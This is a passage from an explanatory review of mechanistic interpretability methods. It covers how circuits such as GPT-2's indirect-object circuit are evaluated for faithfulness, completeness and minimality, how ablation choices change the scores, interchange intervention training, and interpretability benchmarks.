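Each term is 1 if the information is intact and −1 if it points to the wrong name. The name term is 0 if the patched sentence has unrelated names. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name.

If the model works by detecting repetition, repeating both names should cause errors. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Juana had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they instead added a sentence about Kristi, whose name was already repeated, the rate was 0.4%.

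The 26 heads do not do the task alone. Wang and colleagues left every MLP running normally when they tested the circuit, and the model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

### The three criteria

To test a circuit, Wang and colleagues knock out every head outside it, replacing its output with the average over sentences that have the same template but three different names. This keeps the grammar and removes the information about which name is repeated. Let F(C) be the average logit difference of circuit C after this treatment, let M be the whole model, and let A∖B be A without the components in B. The criteria are:

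- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small. This rules out circuits that lack something the behaviour needs.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C. This rules out circuits that match the model only while all their parts work.
- Minimality: for every component v in C, there is some K without v for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. This rules out components that never make a difference.

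Suppose a model has two identical paths, P1 and P2, and scores 1 if either works and 0 if neither does. The circuit P1 is perfectly faithful, since it also scores 1. But if we remove P1 from both the circuit and the model, the circuit scores 0 while the model still scores 1 through P2, so the circuit is incomplete.

The circuit made of both paths is complete. It is also minimal, although removing a component of P1 makes no difference while P2 is working, because the same component becomes necessary once we remove P2 (K = P2). If minimality were defined without K, the components of both paths would fail the test, even though completeness requires them.

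The whole model has a logit difference of 3.56. The circuit's is 3.10, or 87% of that. A circuit can also be unfaithful by doing the task better than the whole model. Without its two negative name movers, this circuit has a logit difference of 4.07.

Completeness is harder to check because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues found little incompleteness when they tried random subsets and whole classes of heads. But a greedy search that built subsets one head at a time found some with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

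To test minimality, they found a subset K for every head such that, with K already removed, removing the head changes the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. The effects vary widely. With the other three inhibition heads gone, removing the fourth can lower the circuit's logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24, while two of the backup name movers change it only from 0.45 to 0.41. The criterion sets no threshold for a "large" effect, so whether those two belong in the circuit is a matter of judgement.

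### Backup heads and the pull between the criteria

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers when they knocked out all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Repeating their path-patching search with those heads knocked out, they found other heads that had begun to write the correct name, and kept the eight strongest that did not belong to other classes of heads. Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers, and the rest attend to the names in other ways.

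A smaller circuit without the backup heads shows why faithfulness is not enough. Its 13 heads come within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit does. But when the researchers knocked out random subsets or whole classes of heads, the model kept far more of its performance than the small circuit did. The greedy search found about equally large failures of completeness in both circuits.

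It is unclear why a model would have spare heads. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout during training had made GPT-2 robust to failing parts. However, McGrath and colleagues report in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that compensation also occurs in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect compensation for many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B.

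Compensation also distorts rankings of heads. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that patching the name movers had an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups, which makes the backups look more important. They then held various later components at their original values to prevent compensation, and averaged the effects over many groups of patched heads. The name movers now scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

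More recent studies often test completeness by removing the circuit and measuring the damage, because sampling too few subsets K gives unreliable results. This amounts to checking only the case where K is the whole circuit. Chen and colleagues show how completeness in this sense conflicts with keeping a circuit small, using a network that computes

output = (A1 AND A2) + (A3 OR A4)

All four inputs are 1, so the intact network outputs 2.

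| Circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Output of the network without it |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 2 | 1 |
| A1, A3, A4 | 1 | 0 |
| All four | 2 | 0 |

The smallest faithful circuit includes both inputs of the AND gate but only one input of the OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour includes one input of the AND gate and both inputs of the OR gate. Only the full set of inputs is faithful and also destroys the behaviour when removed, so a search that rewards faithfulness and small size will discard one of the OR gate's inputs.

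### How the test changes the score

The figure of 87% depends on many choices about the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six, including whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, what to replace their activations with, and at which token positions. Seven earlier studies each made a different combination of choices. Miller and colleagues then changed the test of the indirect-object circuit:

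| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | much higher |
| Use resampling ablation instead of mean ablation | lower |
| Ignore which token positions the circuit specifies | lower |
| Average over more sentences to get the replacement values | higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | much higher |

The first change matters because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as connections between heads at particular positions but tested it by ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues tested it as described, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did.

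The last change can affect the score considerably. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Computing percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. The percentage can be enormous for a sentence on which the model barely prefers either name, and some individual scores in the experiment reached tens of thousands of percent. Even without outliers, the scores varied widely, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single sentences.

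Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies how to ablate the rest of the model. They illustrate this with a transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves this connection unchanged, so the circuit needs it only under zero ablation, which destroys the position information. An earlier study defined the "true" circuit by zero ablation, and three automatic search methods failed to recover it fully. When Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment with the search adapted to single connections, all three methods perfectly recovered the circuit defined by resampling.

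Some of these choices therefore help define the question being asked. Zero ablation suits a study of how GPT-2 comes to produce a name at all, and mean ablation suits a study of how it selects between two names. Other choices should match the claim, so a circuit described as a set of connections needs a test that ablates connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. For the indirect-object circuit, however, the stricter test, which keeps only the selected connections, gave the higher score.

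Researchers still evaluate circuits in different ways. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) computes faithfulness separately for each pair of prompts, averages the results, and selects the smallest circuit whose average reaches 85%. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) still uses Wang and colleagues' criteria. It kept 67 heads and the late MLPs, and replaced the other heads' outputs at the final query with averages over ordinary text. The model's margin for the right answer fell from 1.13 to below −0.7, so by that test the circuit explained nothing, but the result depended heavily on the replacement values. The software package *CircuitKIT* (2026) offers six kinds of evaluation because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of two search methods.

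### Statistical tests of published circuits

A score of 87% is also hard to judge without something to compare it with. Shi and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, addressed this by turning the idea of a perfect circuit into three hypotheses:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the model are about equally likely to do better than the other. The circuit may win between 40% and 60% of the time.
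- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's performance on an input has no statistical relation to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection changes the circuit's performance more than removing a connection from a random path that the researchers had added to it. It must do so in over 90% of comparisons.

Each test starts by assuming that the hypothesis holds, and the circuit fails if the data reject it.

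| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled transformers | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (names the next variable in a program's documentation), small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than ("from the year 1973 to the year 19"), GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

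(The paper's caption describes a tick as a rejected hypothesis, but its text treats ticks as passes, which is also the only reading on which the compiled circuits succeed.)

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a test with too little data can fail to reject a false hypothesis, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens. Equivalence is also a strict standard. The test counts how often the circuit does worse than the model, not by how much, so a circuit that is always slightly worse fails.

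The researchers therefore also compared the circuits with random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four circuits found in trained models did more damage than removing a random circuit of equal size from the rest of the network. However, when removal meant substituting activations from altered prompts, removing either of the two GPT-2 circuits did more damage than removing the whole model. This did not happen with zero ablation, so the researchers warn against relying on removal alone.

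Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness, so neither circuit was minimal.

This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found every head necessary, but the two groups used different tests. Shi and colleagues removed single connections from an otherwise intact circuit, whereas Wang and colleagues could first remove any set K that exposed a head's contribution. A backup head that does nothing while the name movers work can easily fail the statistical test and still pass the original criterion. A complete circuit with backup components is therefore likely to fail the statistical test for minimality.

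### Consistency and specificity

A circuit could pass these tests and still reveal little about a particular task, for example if its components are needed for every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) proposes two further properties. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same components matter across inputs, and specific if removing it hurts performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit would.

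They examined six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and school science questions, in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each input, they selected the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effects. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected for at least half of the inputs. They built circuits from whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and, separately, from single MLP neurons, using two methods of estimating effects, EAP-IG and RelP.

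| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an input's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits are consistent but barely specific, and neuron circuits are the reverse. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. These blocks plausibly do general work that any task needs, so removing them hurts performance on every task. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions as zero ablation, including low specificity.

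There were exceptions. Removing components that belonged to the addition circuit but not to another task's circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and only 25% on the other tasks. The neurons selected for indirect object identification were not specific to that task, because removing them left the model's accuracy on it unchanged. Components can also recur across inputs without being important. Removing the recurring components for Boolean logic did little more damage than removing random ones.

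Circuits can also be built from features learned by sparse autoencoders, a possible compromise between whole components and neurons. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, these feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Li and Subramani also consider the possibility that overlap between circuits is not a defect, since a model may reuse the same components for many tasks. In that case, a component circuit can be accurate for a task without explaining what distinguishes that task from others, and editing one of its components is likely to affect other tasks.

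Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a score that accounts for a circuit's specificity. Their "kill" score measures the damage to a task from patching its circuit, as a share of the damage from patching every candidate component. Their "net" score subtracts the average share of damage to other tasks from the kill score. A circuit with a kill score of 0.9 that does 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 of the possible damage to three other tasks has a net score of 0.7. Across five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B, their method, which ranks heads by their effects in groups, beat gradient-based rankings on both scores and did at least as well as patching heads one at a time. They considered only attention heads, so their circuits could not include the MLP blocks that dominated Li and Subramani's shared components.

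## Where the high-level algorithm comes from

Causal abstraction tests whether a candidate algorithm fits a network, but someone has to supply the candidate. Even if researchers find a circuit first, they must still work out what each head computes. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe proposing candidates as "highly ad hoc" and note that for complex tasks it is often unclear how to write down even one plausible algorithm.

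### Candidates from the task itself

Usually a researcher thinks of ways to solve the task and writes each one down as a causal model. The candidates for hierarchical equality and Alpaca's price task came about this way. In a simpler case, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, until it made no mistakes. A layer in the middle of the network might hold one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total, which gives seven candidates with one intermediate variable each. They ran distributed alignment search (DAS) for every candidate at every layer.

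| Intermediate variable | Fit |
|---|---|
| X, Y or Z alone | good up to layer 4, then declining |
| X + Y, X + Z or Y + Z | partial in the middle layers, best for X + Y |
| X + Y + Z | perfect in every layer |

The last row is uninformative, because an algorithm that stores only the answer fits any network that gets the answer right, provided the patched subspace is large enough. None of the other candidates fits the layers between 4 and 11. X + Y fits best there, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at Y it has access to X but not Z.

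The network's method may also be one that nobody would think to list. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a small transformer that learned to do modular addition with a Fourier transform, a strategy researchers understood only in retrospect, and image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. With such networks, every candidate on a hand-written list may score badly, which would also happen if researchers were looking in the wrong part of the network. Or a natural but wrong candidate, such as "there is a fish in the picture", may score well because the test images all show fish and fingers together.

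### Repairing a candidate that partly fits

When 78% of interchange interventions succeed, the failures may have something in common, and that may be a distinction the algorithm lacks. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turn this idea into a recipe with four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that later failures are failures of the explanation.
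2. Find a candidate alignment for one high-level variable, for example with DAS.
3. Draw a graph with one node per input, and connect two inputs if swapping the variable between them gives the predicted answer in both directions. Search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. This group is one bucket, and the remaining inputs form another or go through the search again.
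4. Train a classifier to predict an input's bucket, either from labels that people supply or from the features of a sparse autoencoder, and check it on new inputs.

The researcher then looks at what the inputs in a bucket share, adds the missing variable to the algorithm and repeats the steps.

Li and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small after training it on a logic task. The prompt contains six tokens, t0 to t5, and the answer depends on three comparisons:

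U: t2 ≠ t4

V: t0 ≠ t5

W: t1 = t3

answer = (U and V) or W

The formula (U or W) and (V or W) gives the same answers, so the network's accuracy of 99.7% does not show which of the two it uses. The researchers started with an algorithm that had no intermediate variables and searched for places in the network that carry the answer. DAS found the answer at the end of the prompt, as expected. It also found a direction at an earlier token, in layer 7, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 78%.

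We can derive that number by assuming that this direction carries only W. After a swap, the network then combines W from the source with "U and V" from the base, whereas the hypothesis predicts the source's answer.

| "U and V" in the base | "U and V" in the source | Network's answer | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | source's W | source's W |
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | source's W |
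| false | true | source's W | true |

Pairs of inputs that agree on "U and V" always match, and pairs that disagree match only when the source's W is true, which is half the time. Each comparison is true half the time, so 3/8 of the pairs disagree on "U and V". The expected score is 1 − 3/8 × 1/2, or about 81%, close to the measured value. One bucket contained the inputs where "U and V" is false and the other contained those where it is true, so the researchers added "U and V" to the algorithm as a variable.

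They then repeated the procedure for "U and V" and found a partial match at another token, in layer 5. In the resulting bucket, U was always false. The missing variable is harder to identify here because, if the direction encodes U, the inputs with U false form a consistent group, but so do all the inputs that share a value of V, and each group contains half of the inputs. Separate searches for the individual variables found U at this token and W at the earlier one. Together, the results favour (U and V) or W over the equivalent formula.

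The method recovered this algorithm without starting from the formula, but the researchers already knew which three comparisons mattered and used them to label the inputs. Li and colleagues therefore describe it as a structured program search within a given task, and they have mostly tried it on single-variable hypotheses.

They also applied it to language models that they had not trained for the purpose. Gemma 2 2B read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question such as who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the name by the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of the input pairs were interchangeable, and the inputs that fitted the hypothesis were mainly questions about the first three statements and the last one. A classifier that used sparse autoencoder features to select inputs raised the IIA to 98%. Earlier researchers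 had found the same pattern by inspecting each position, so this is a fair check on the method. The result shows where the positional account holds, but not how Gemma handles the middle statements.

A dense bucket can also be uninformative. In Llama 3.1 8B, a version of DAS meant to isolate the language of a city had an IIA of 14.3%. Bucketing found two groups with scores of about 98%, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language between two cities in the same group should change nothing, so the high scores are little evidence that the subspace carries language. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few large clusters and does not represent the attribute in general.

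### Using several algorithms at once

Partial algorithms can also be kept unchanged, each for the inputs it fits. An early version of this idea appears in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeded. Pîslar and colleagues go further by combining several algorithms into one causal model. The input determines which algorithm's intermediate variables are active, and the others stay empty. One such model might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and compute the total directly when X is larger.

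Some inputs may fit none of the informative algorithms. Those go to the trivial algorithm, which stores only the answer. The strength of a combined model is

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial algorithm / all inputs)

Assigning every input to the trivial algorithm gives perfect faithfulness, measured by IIA, but a strength of zero. Assigning every input to one informative algorithm gives a strength of 1 and usually a lower IIA. To find the best compromise, Pîslar and colleagues set a minimum IIA and compute, for each algorithm, which pairs of inputs can be swapped successfully. They rank the inputs by how many successful swaps they take part in, and add them to a group one by one while the group's average IIA stays above the minimum. They assign the largest group to its algorithm, then repeat the procedure with the remaining inputs.

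On the addition task, combinations covered more inputs than single algorithms in layer 7 when the required IIA was 90% or more. The gain was clearer on a logic task with 64 possible inputs, such as not((not X) and Y). In layer 10, one candidate variable was the operator directly in front of X, and another was the value of X after applying both that operator and the outer one. Each fitted fewer than half of the inputs perfectly, but together they covered 88%. This layer may have finished processing X for some inputs but not for others. When the required IIA was 80%, each algorithm covered all the inputs on its own, so combining them added nothing.

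This is evidence that a network trained in the ordinary way can be at different steps of an algorithm on different inputs. But the IIA of a combination is computed only from swaps between inputs in the same group. If two algorithms each cover half of the inputs, half of all possible pairs go untested. The grouping is also a list of inputs, not a rule for assigning them to algorithms. A list is enough for a task with 64 or 1,000 inputs, but it gives no prediction for an input outside it. The classifier in the bucketing recipe is one way to supply such a rule.

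### Automating the search

With both methods, a person still has to name the variables. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) gives more of the work to an AI agent. At the validation stage, the agent receives the current hypothesis and a plan for testing it, reads example code, and writes and runs its own experiments on a transformer. Its instructions require at least one causal intervention in each experiment, but ablation counts, so an experiment does not have to test what a component computes.

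Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an algorithm without specifying what the algorithm is. They first alter components outside a network's known circuit, which should produce variants that implement the same algorithm. Then they check whether the network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network, measuring similarity by how well a linear map turns one set of activations into the other. If the two networks share an algorithm, each of the two similarities should be equally likely to be the higher one. The score, called congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if each network always resembles its own variants more.

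To calibrate the score, they wrote six algorithms that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, and made 100 transformers for each. Four of the algorithms sort the numbers and two count them. The average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. On indirect object identification, congruity was 0.73 among the Pythia models and 0.92 among the GPT-2 models, but only 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found different circuits in the two families. The method could let researchers study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But models in the same family also share an architecture and training data, which could also explain why their activations are similar. The method also needs a circuit before it can produce the variants.

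### Training the algorithm in

A developer who wants a particular algorithm can also train the network to implement it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention training (IIT) for this purpose. IIT fixes in advance which neurons should carry which variable, then changes the network's weights to minimise the same loss as DAS. This loss is a sum over pairs of base and source, and it shrinks as the network's answers after the swaps approach the algorithm's. DAS instead learns the alignment for a finished network. In IIT, the weights before the swap affect the result through both the base run and the source run, so they receive two updates.

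If the loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network with respect to the swapped variable. No term in the sum can be negative, so each must be zero, and the network and the algorithm therefore agree after every swap. The converse is false, because the answers can all match while the loss is above zero. Cross-entropy never reaches zero for a network with finite scores, so in practice researchers have to check the IIA.

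A small network for "p and q" illustrates the training:

h1 = 0.45p + 0.05q

h2 = 0.05p + 0.5q

output = h1 + h2 − 1, with the answer "true" if the output is above zero

The network answers all four inputs correctly. But if h1 should carry p and h2 should carry q, only 26 of the 32 swaps give the right answer. Taking h1 from (1, 0) and h2 from (0, 1) gives an output of 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, so the network answers "false" even though both variables should be 1. One training step on this case changes 0.45 to 0.5012 and 0.5 to 0.5512, and slightly adjusts the output rule. The same swap now gives an output of 0.13, and all 32 swaps succeed.

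In a larger experiment, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training images leave out certain digits in certain corners, such as 1, 2 and 3 in the top right, to test whether the network can still handle them there.

| Training of an image network (ResNet18) | Test accuracy | Test IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 20.6% |
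| Standard, with extra images made by swapping corners | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| IIT | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| IIT, without swaps between different corners | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| IIT, plus training to predict each digit from its neurons | 96.0% | 96.6% |

The fourth row suggests that much of the benefit comes from swaps between corners, which give later layers digits in positions where they never appear in the training images. On the training images, the standard network already had an IIA of 88.8%, probably because convolutional layers keep information near its original location. The baseline is high, though, since about half of the swaps replace a digit that the pointer does not select, so they should leave the answer unchanged.

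The gains were smaller when a network had to follow commands in a grid world. On routes longer than any in training, standard training produced the correct action sequence 5.7% of the time, IIT 10.2%, and IIT combined with training to predict the variables 25.8%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses IIT to predict glucose in patients with type 1 diabetes.

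BERT reached perfect accuracy on a difficult language inference test after training on extra examples made from the algorithm's structure, but its IIA stayed very low. IIT brought both scores close to 100% when the variable was in layer 6 or later. So perfect accuracy on new combinations of words does not mean that the network uses the algorithm that generated the extra examples, at least in the layers tested.

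### Strict training and networks with known circuits

IIT never swaps the parts of the network that have no counterpart in the algorithm, so those parts can still affect the answer. Suppose the algorithm computes v = 3x and returns v + 2, and the network has three neurons:

a = 3x, b = x, c = −x

output = a + b + c + 2

If a carries v, every swap of a succeeds, because b and c cancel. But if the base is 1 and the source is 4, swapping b alone changes the output from 5 to 8, even though the algorithm has no variable corresponding to b.

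Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, add a second loss to interchange intervention training (IIT). Their method, strict IIT, also swaps parts of the network that are not aligned with the algorithm and penalises any departure from the correct answer for the base input. They used it to build 86 small transformers with known circuits. For 85 of them, the algorithm came from a transformer compiled from a program, and for the last it was a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. They trained the 16 main networks until every aligned swap gave the algorithm's answer and every unaligned swap left the answer unchanged. Networks trained with plain IIT also passed all the aligned swaps, but components outside the intended circuit often affected the output.

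Compiled transformers also have known circuits, but most of their weights and activations are zero. The strictly trained networks have weights distributed much like those of ordinary networks. The researchers ran an automatic circuit search on all three kinds of network and ablated the components it rejected. After ablation, the accuracy of the strictly trained networks was closer to that of the ordinary networks than the accuracy of the compiled ones was.

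Whether the intended circuits fully describe these networks depends on the ablation method. With mean ablation, only components in the circuit affect the answer. With zero ablation, other components do too, because strict training allows an unaligned component to make a constant contribution that the rest of the network relies on. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may therefore not be entirely accurate, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

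They regard the networks as a minimum test for interpretability methods, arguing that a method that fails on such small networks will not work on the largest language models. This is less certain for gradient-based methods. The strictly trained networks have very small gradients, possibly because they were trained to perfect scores, so such a method could fail on them and still work on an ordinary network. Success on these networks is also weak evidence that a method will work on a language model, since each network performs a single task and a language model performs many.

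## How the methods compare, in theory and on benchmarks

Mediation analysis, interchange interventions, causal scrubbing and circuit tests all change a network's activations and compare the outcome with a prediction. Geiger and colleagues propose causal abstraction as a common language for these methods and several others, with the claim under test expressed as a small causal model and the experiment as a set of interventions. An earlier version of their work, *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023), called mediation analysis, circuit-based explanations and some other methods "special cases" of causal abstraction analysis.

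| Method | Translation |
|---|---|
| Tests of inputs and outputs only | two-variable chain: input → output |
| Causal mediation | three-variable chain: input → mediator → output |
| Path patching | interchange interventions that insert the results of other interchange interventions |
| Ablation, circuit analysis, causal scrubbing | three-variable collider: input → output ← ablated part |
| Sparse autoencoders, distributed alignment search (DAS) | change of coordinates (a bijective translation) |
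| Activation steering | intervention with a value that no input need produce |

A collider is a variable with two separate causes. A circuit's output can be treated as a collider whose causes are the input and a switch that determines whether the rest of the network is ablated. The claim that the circuit is sufficient then means that the switch doesn't change the output. Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Sparse autoencoders only approximate a bijective translation, which loses no information, because they reconstruct activations imperfectly.

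### Mediation as a chain

To translate mediation analysis, we take the chain input → M → output as the candidate algorithm. In this algorithm M alone determines the output, so if we give M its value from the source, the output must equal the source's output. The chain is therefore an abstraction of the network only if, for every base and source,

Y(base, M(source)) = Y(source, M(source))

Subtracting the base's ordinary output, Y(base, M(base)), from both sides turns the left side into the indirect effect and the right side into the total effect. The chain fits if and only if the two are equal for every pair of inputs, meaning the whole effect passes through M.

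The invented network from the section on mediation has a mediator m = 2x. When it outputs x + m, changing x from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 3 and an indirect effect through m of 2, so the chain x → m → output does not fit the network. The chain would fit a network that outputs 1.5m, where both effects are 3.

The chain also fails for the version that outputs ReLU(x + m − 1), because the indirect effect (1) is smaller than the total effect (2). The direct effect is zero, which could mislead a researcher into concluding that the whole effect passes through m. The missing part comes from the direct effect of the reverse change. A researcher who tests the chain cannot make this mistake, because the chain has to hold in both directions.

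Most real mediators carry only part of an effect, so a causal chain through one of them is an approximate abstraction. In the causal tracing experiments on GPT-2 XL, if the chain "subject → one state in layer 15 → answer" were exact, restoring that state would recover all 18.6 percentage points of lost probability. Restoring it recovered 8.7 points, so the chain is off by 9.9 points on average.

### Where causal scrubbing and causal abstraction disagree

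Complete mediation is literally a special case of causal abstraction. Causal scrubbing fits that description more loosely, because it makes only replacements that should not matter if the hypothesis being tested is true. Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions each accept some false hypotheses that the other rejects.

In the odd-or-even network, neurons A and B carry the parities of the two digits. Someone could claim instead that each neuron stores both digits and that the network reads the answer from A alone. Causal scrubbing must then give A and B activations from the same pair of digits, so it can at most replace the whole input with another whose sum has the same parity. The answer never changes, and the false claim scores 100%.

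An interchange intervention shows that the claim is wrong. If the claim were true, a network run on the base input (7, 4) with A's activation taken from a run on (6, 5) would answer "odd", because 6 + 5 = 11. The network instead answers "even", because it combines the even first digit of (6, 5) with the even second digit of (7, 4).

Redundant copies can produce the opposite result. Imagine a network that decides whether a number lies between 5 and 10. Five neurons each hold the answer, and the output is their majority vote. A false hypothesis describes the neurons differently:

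- Two neurons record whether the number is at least 5.
- Two neurons record whether it is at most 10.
- One neuron records whether both are true.
- The output is "yes" if at least four of the five say yes.

This hypothesis passes every test if we swap one neuron at a time. Changing one of the five votes never changes the network's majority. In the false algorithm, a number in the range keeps at least four yes votes after any single swap, and a number outside it never gets more than three.

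Causal scrubbing replaces several neurons at once. Suppose the possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18, and the reference input is 7. The hypothesis allows the first two neurons to take their activations from 18, because 18 is also at least 5, and the next two from 1, because 1 is also at most 10. Each of these four neurons has an even chance of voting "no", and the network wrongly answers "no" if three or more do, which happens 5 times in 16. The test therefore rejects the hypothesis. Interchange interventions also reject it if we swap several variables together, which is a good reason to do so.

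Causal scrubbing remains stricter in one respect, because it gives each path its own copy of the input, so a component can take different values on different paths. An ordinary interchange intervention sets a component to the same value on every path. An algorithm that is an exact abstraction could therefore still fail causal scrubbing. Path patching can also give a component different values on different paths.

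Both tests compare only final outputs, which makes them too lenient in some cases and too strict in others. If a network always answers "true", any algorithm that ends with "true" passes, whatever steps come before. Causal abstraction also requires the intermediate variables to match. Suppose instead that a network simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is extremely sensitive to small changes, and the algorithm does the same calculation with less precise numbers. Every step of the algorithm is almost exactly right, but the rounding errors grow until the final positions disagree, and both tests reject it.

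So the common language helps researchers state what each test assumes, and it can expose a gap like the one in the ReLU network, but they cannot use it to predict which algorithm or coordinates will fit a given network. Its most practical consequence is that researchers can treat neurons, sparse autoencoder features and DAS directions as choices of coordinates, run the same interventions in each, and compare the scores.

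### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Two benchmarks from 2024 compared methods in narrow areas. CausalGym, by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, covers linguistic tasks. Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on the other, RAVEL, by Huang and colleagues. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), covers more tasks, models and methods. Its four language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

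One of the benchmark's two tracks scores methods for locating variables. For each variable in a given algorithm, an entrant submits a location in the network, a change of coordinates and its inverse, and a list of the coordinates they claim carry the variable. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on fixed pairs of inputs, some of which the organisers keep private. The organisers exclude pairs where the model answers either input wrongly.

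In the addition task, for example, the variable is the carry from the ones column. If the base is 17 + 25, which has a carry, and the source is 30 + 47, which doesn't, inserting the source's carry value into the base should change the answer from 42 to 32. The other tasks are indirect object identification, RAVEL's questions about cities, and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one about the colours of objects and one from a school science test.

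Mueller and colleagues compared five ways of choosing what to patch. The simplest replaces the whole state at one layer and token. Three others train a mask to select the single neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), or features of publicly available sparse autoencoders, respectively, whose replacement best reproduces the algorithm's answers. The fifth is DAS. The table gives the average IIA over layers in percent, with the best layer in brackets.

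| What the patch replaces | Position of the right option, colour questions, Gemma 2 2B | Continent of a city, Llama 3.1 8B | Carry, Llama 3.1 8B | Carry, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 77 (93) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) | 31 (35) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (84) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) | 33 (43) |
| Selected principal components | 52 (81) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) | 32 (44) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) | 32 (44) |
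| Whole state | 44 (77) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) | 29 (35) |

DAS usually scores highest, as expected, since it is the only method here that learns its coordinates from the algorithm's answers. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons overall and often did worse, though in a few cases, such as the continent of a city in Gemma, their best layer scored a point higher. The comparison covers only variables that a researcher has already named, so it provides little evidence of how well autoencoders help people find variables they had not thought of.

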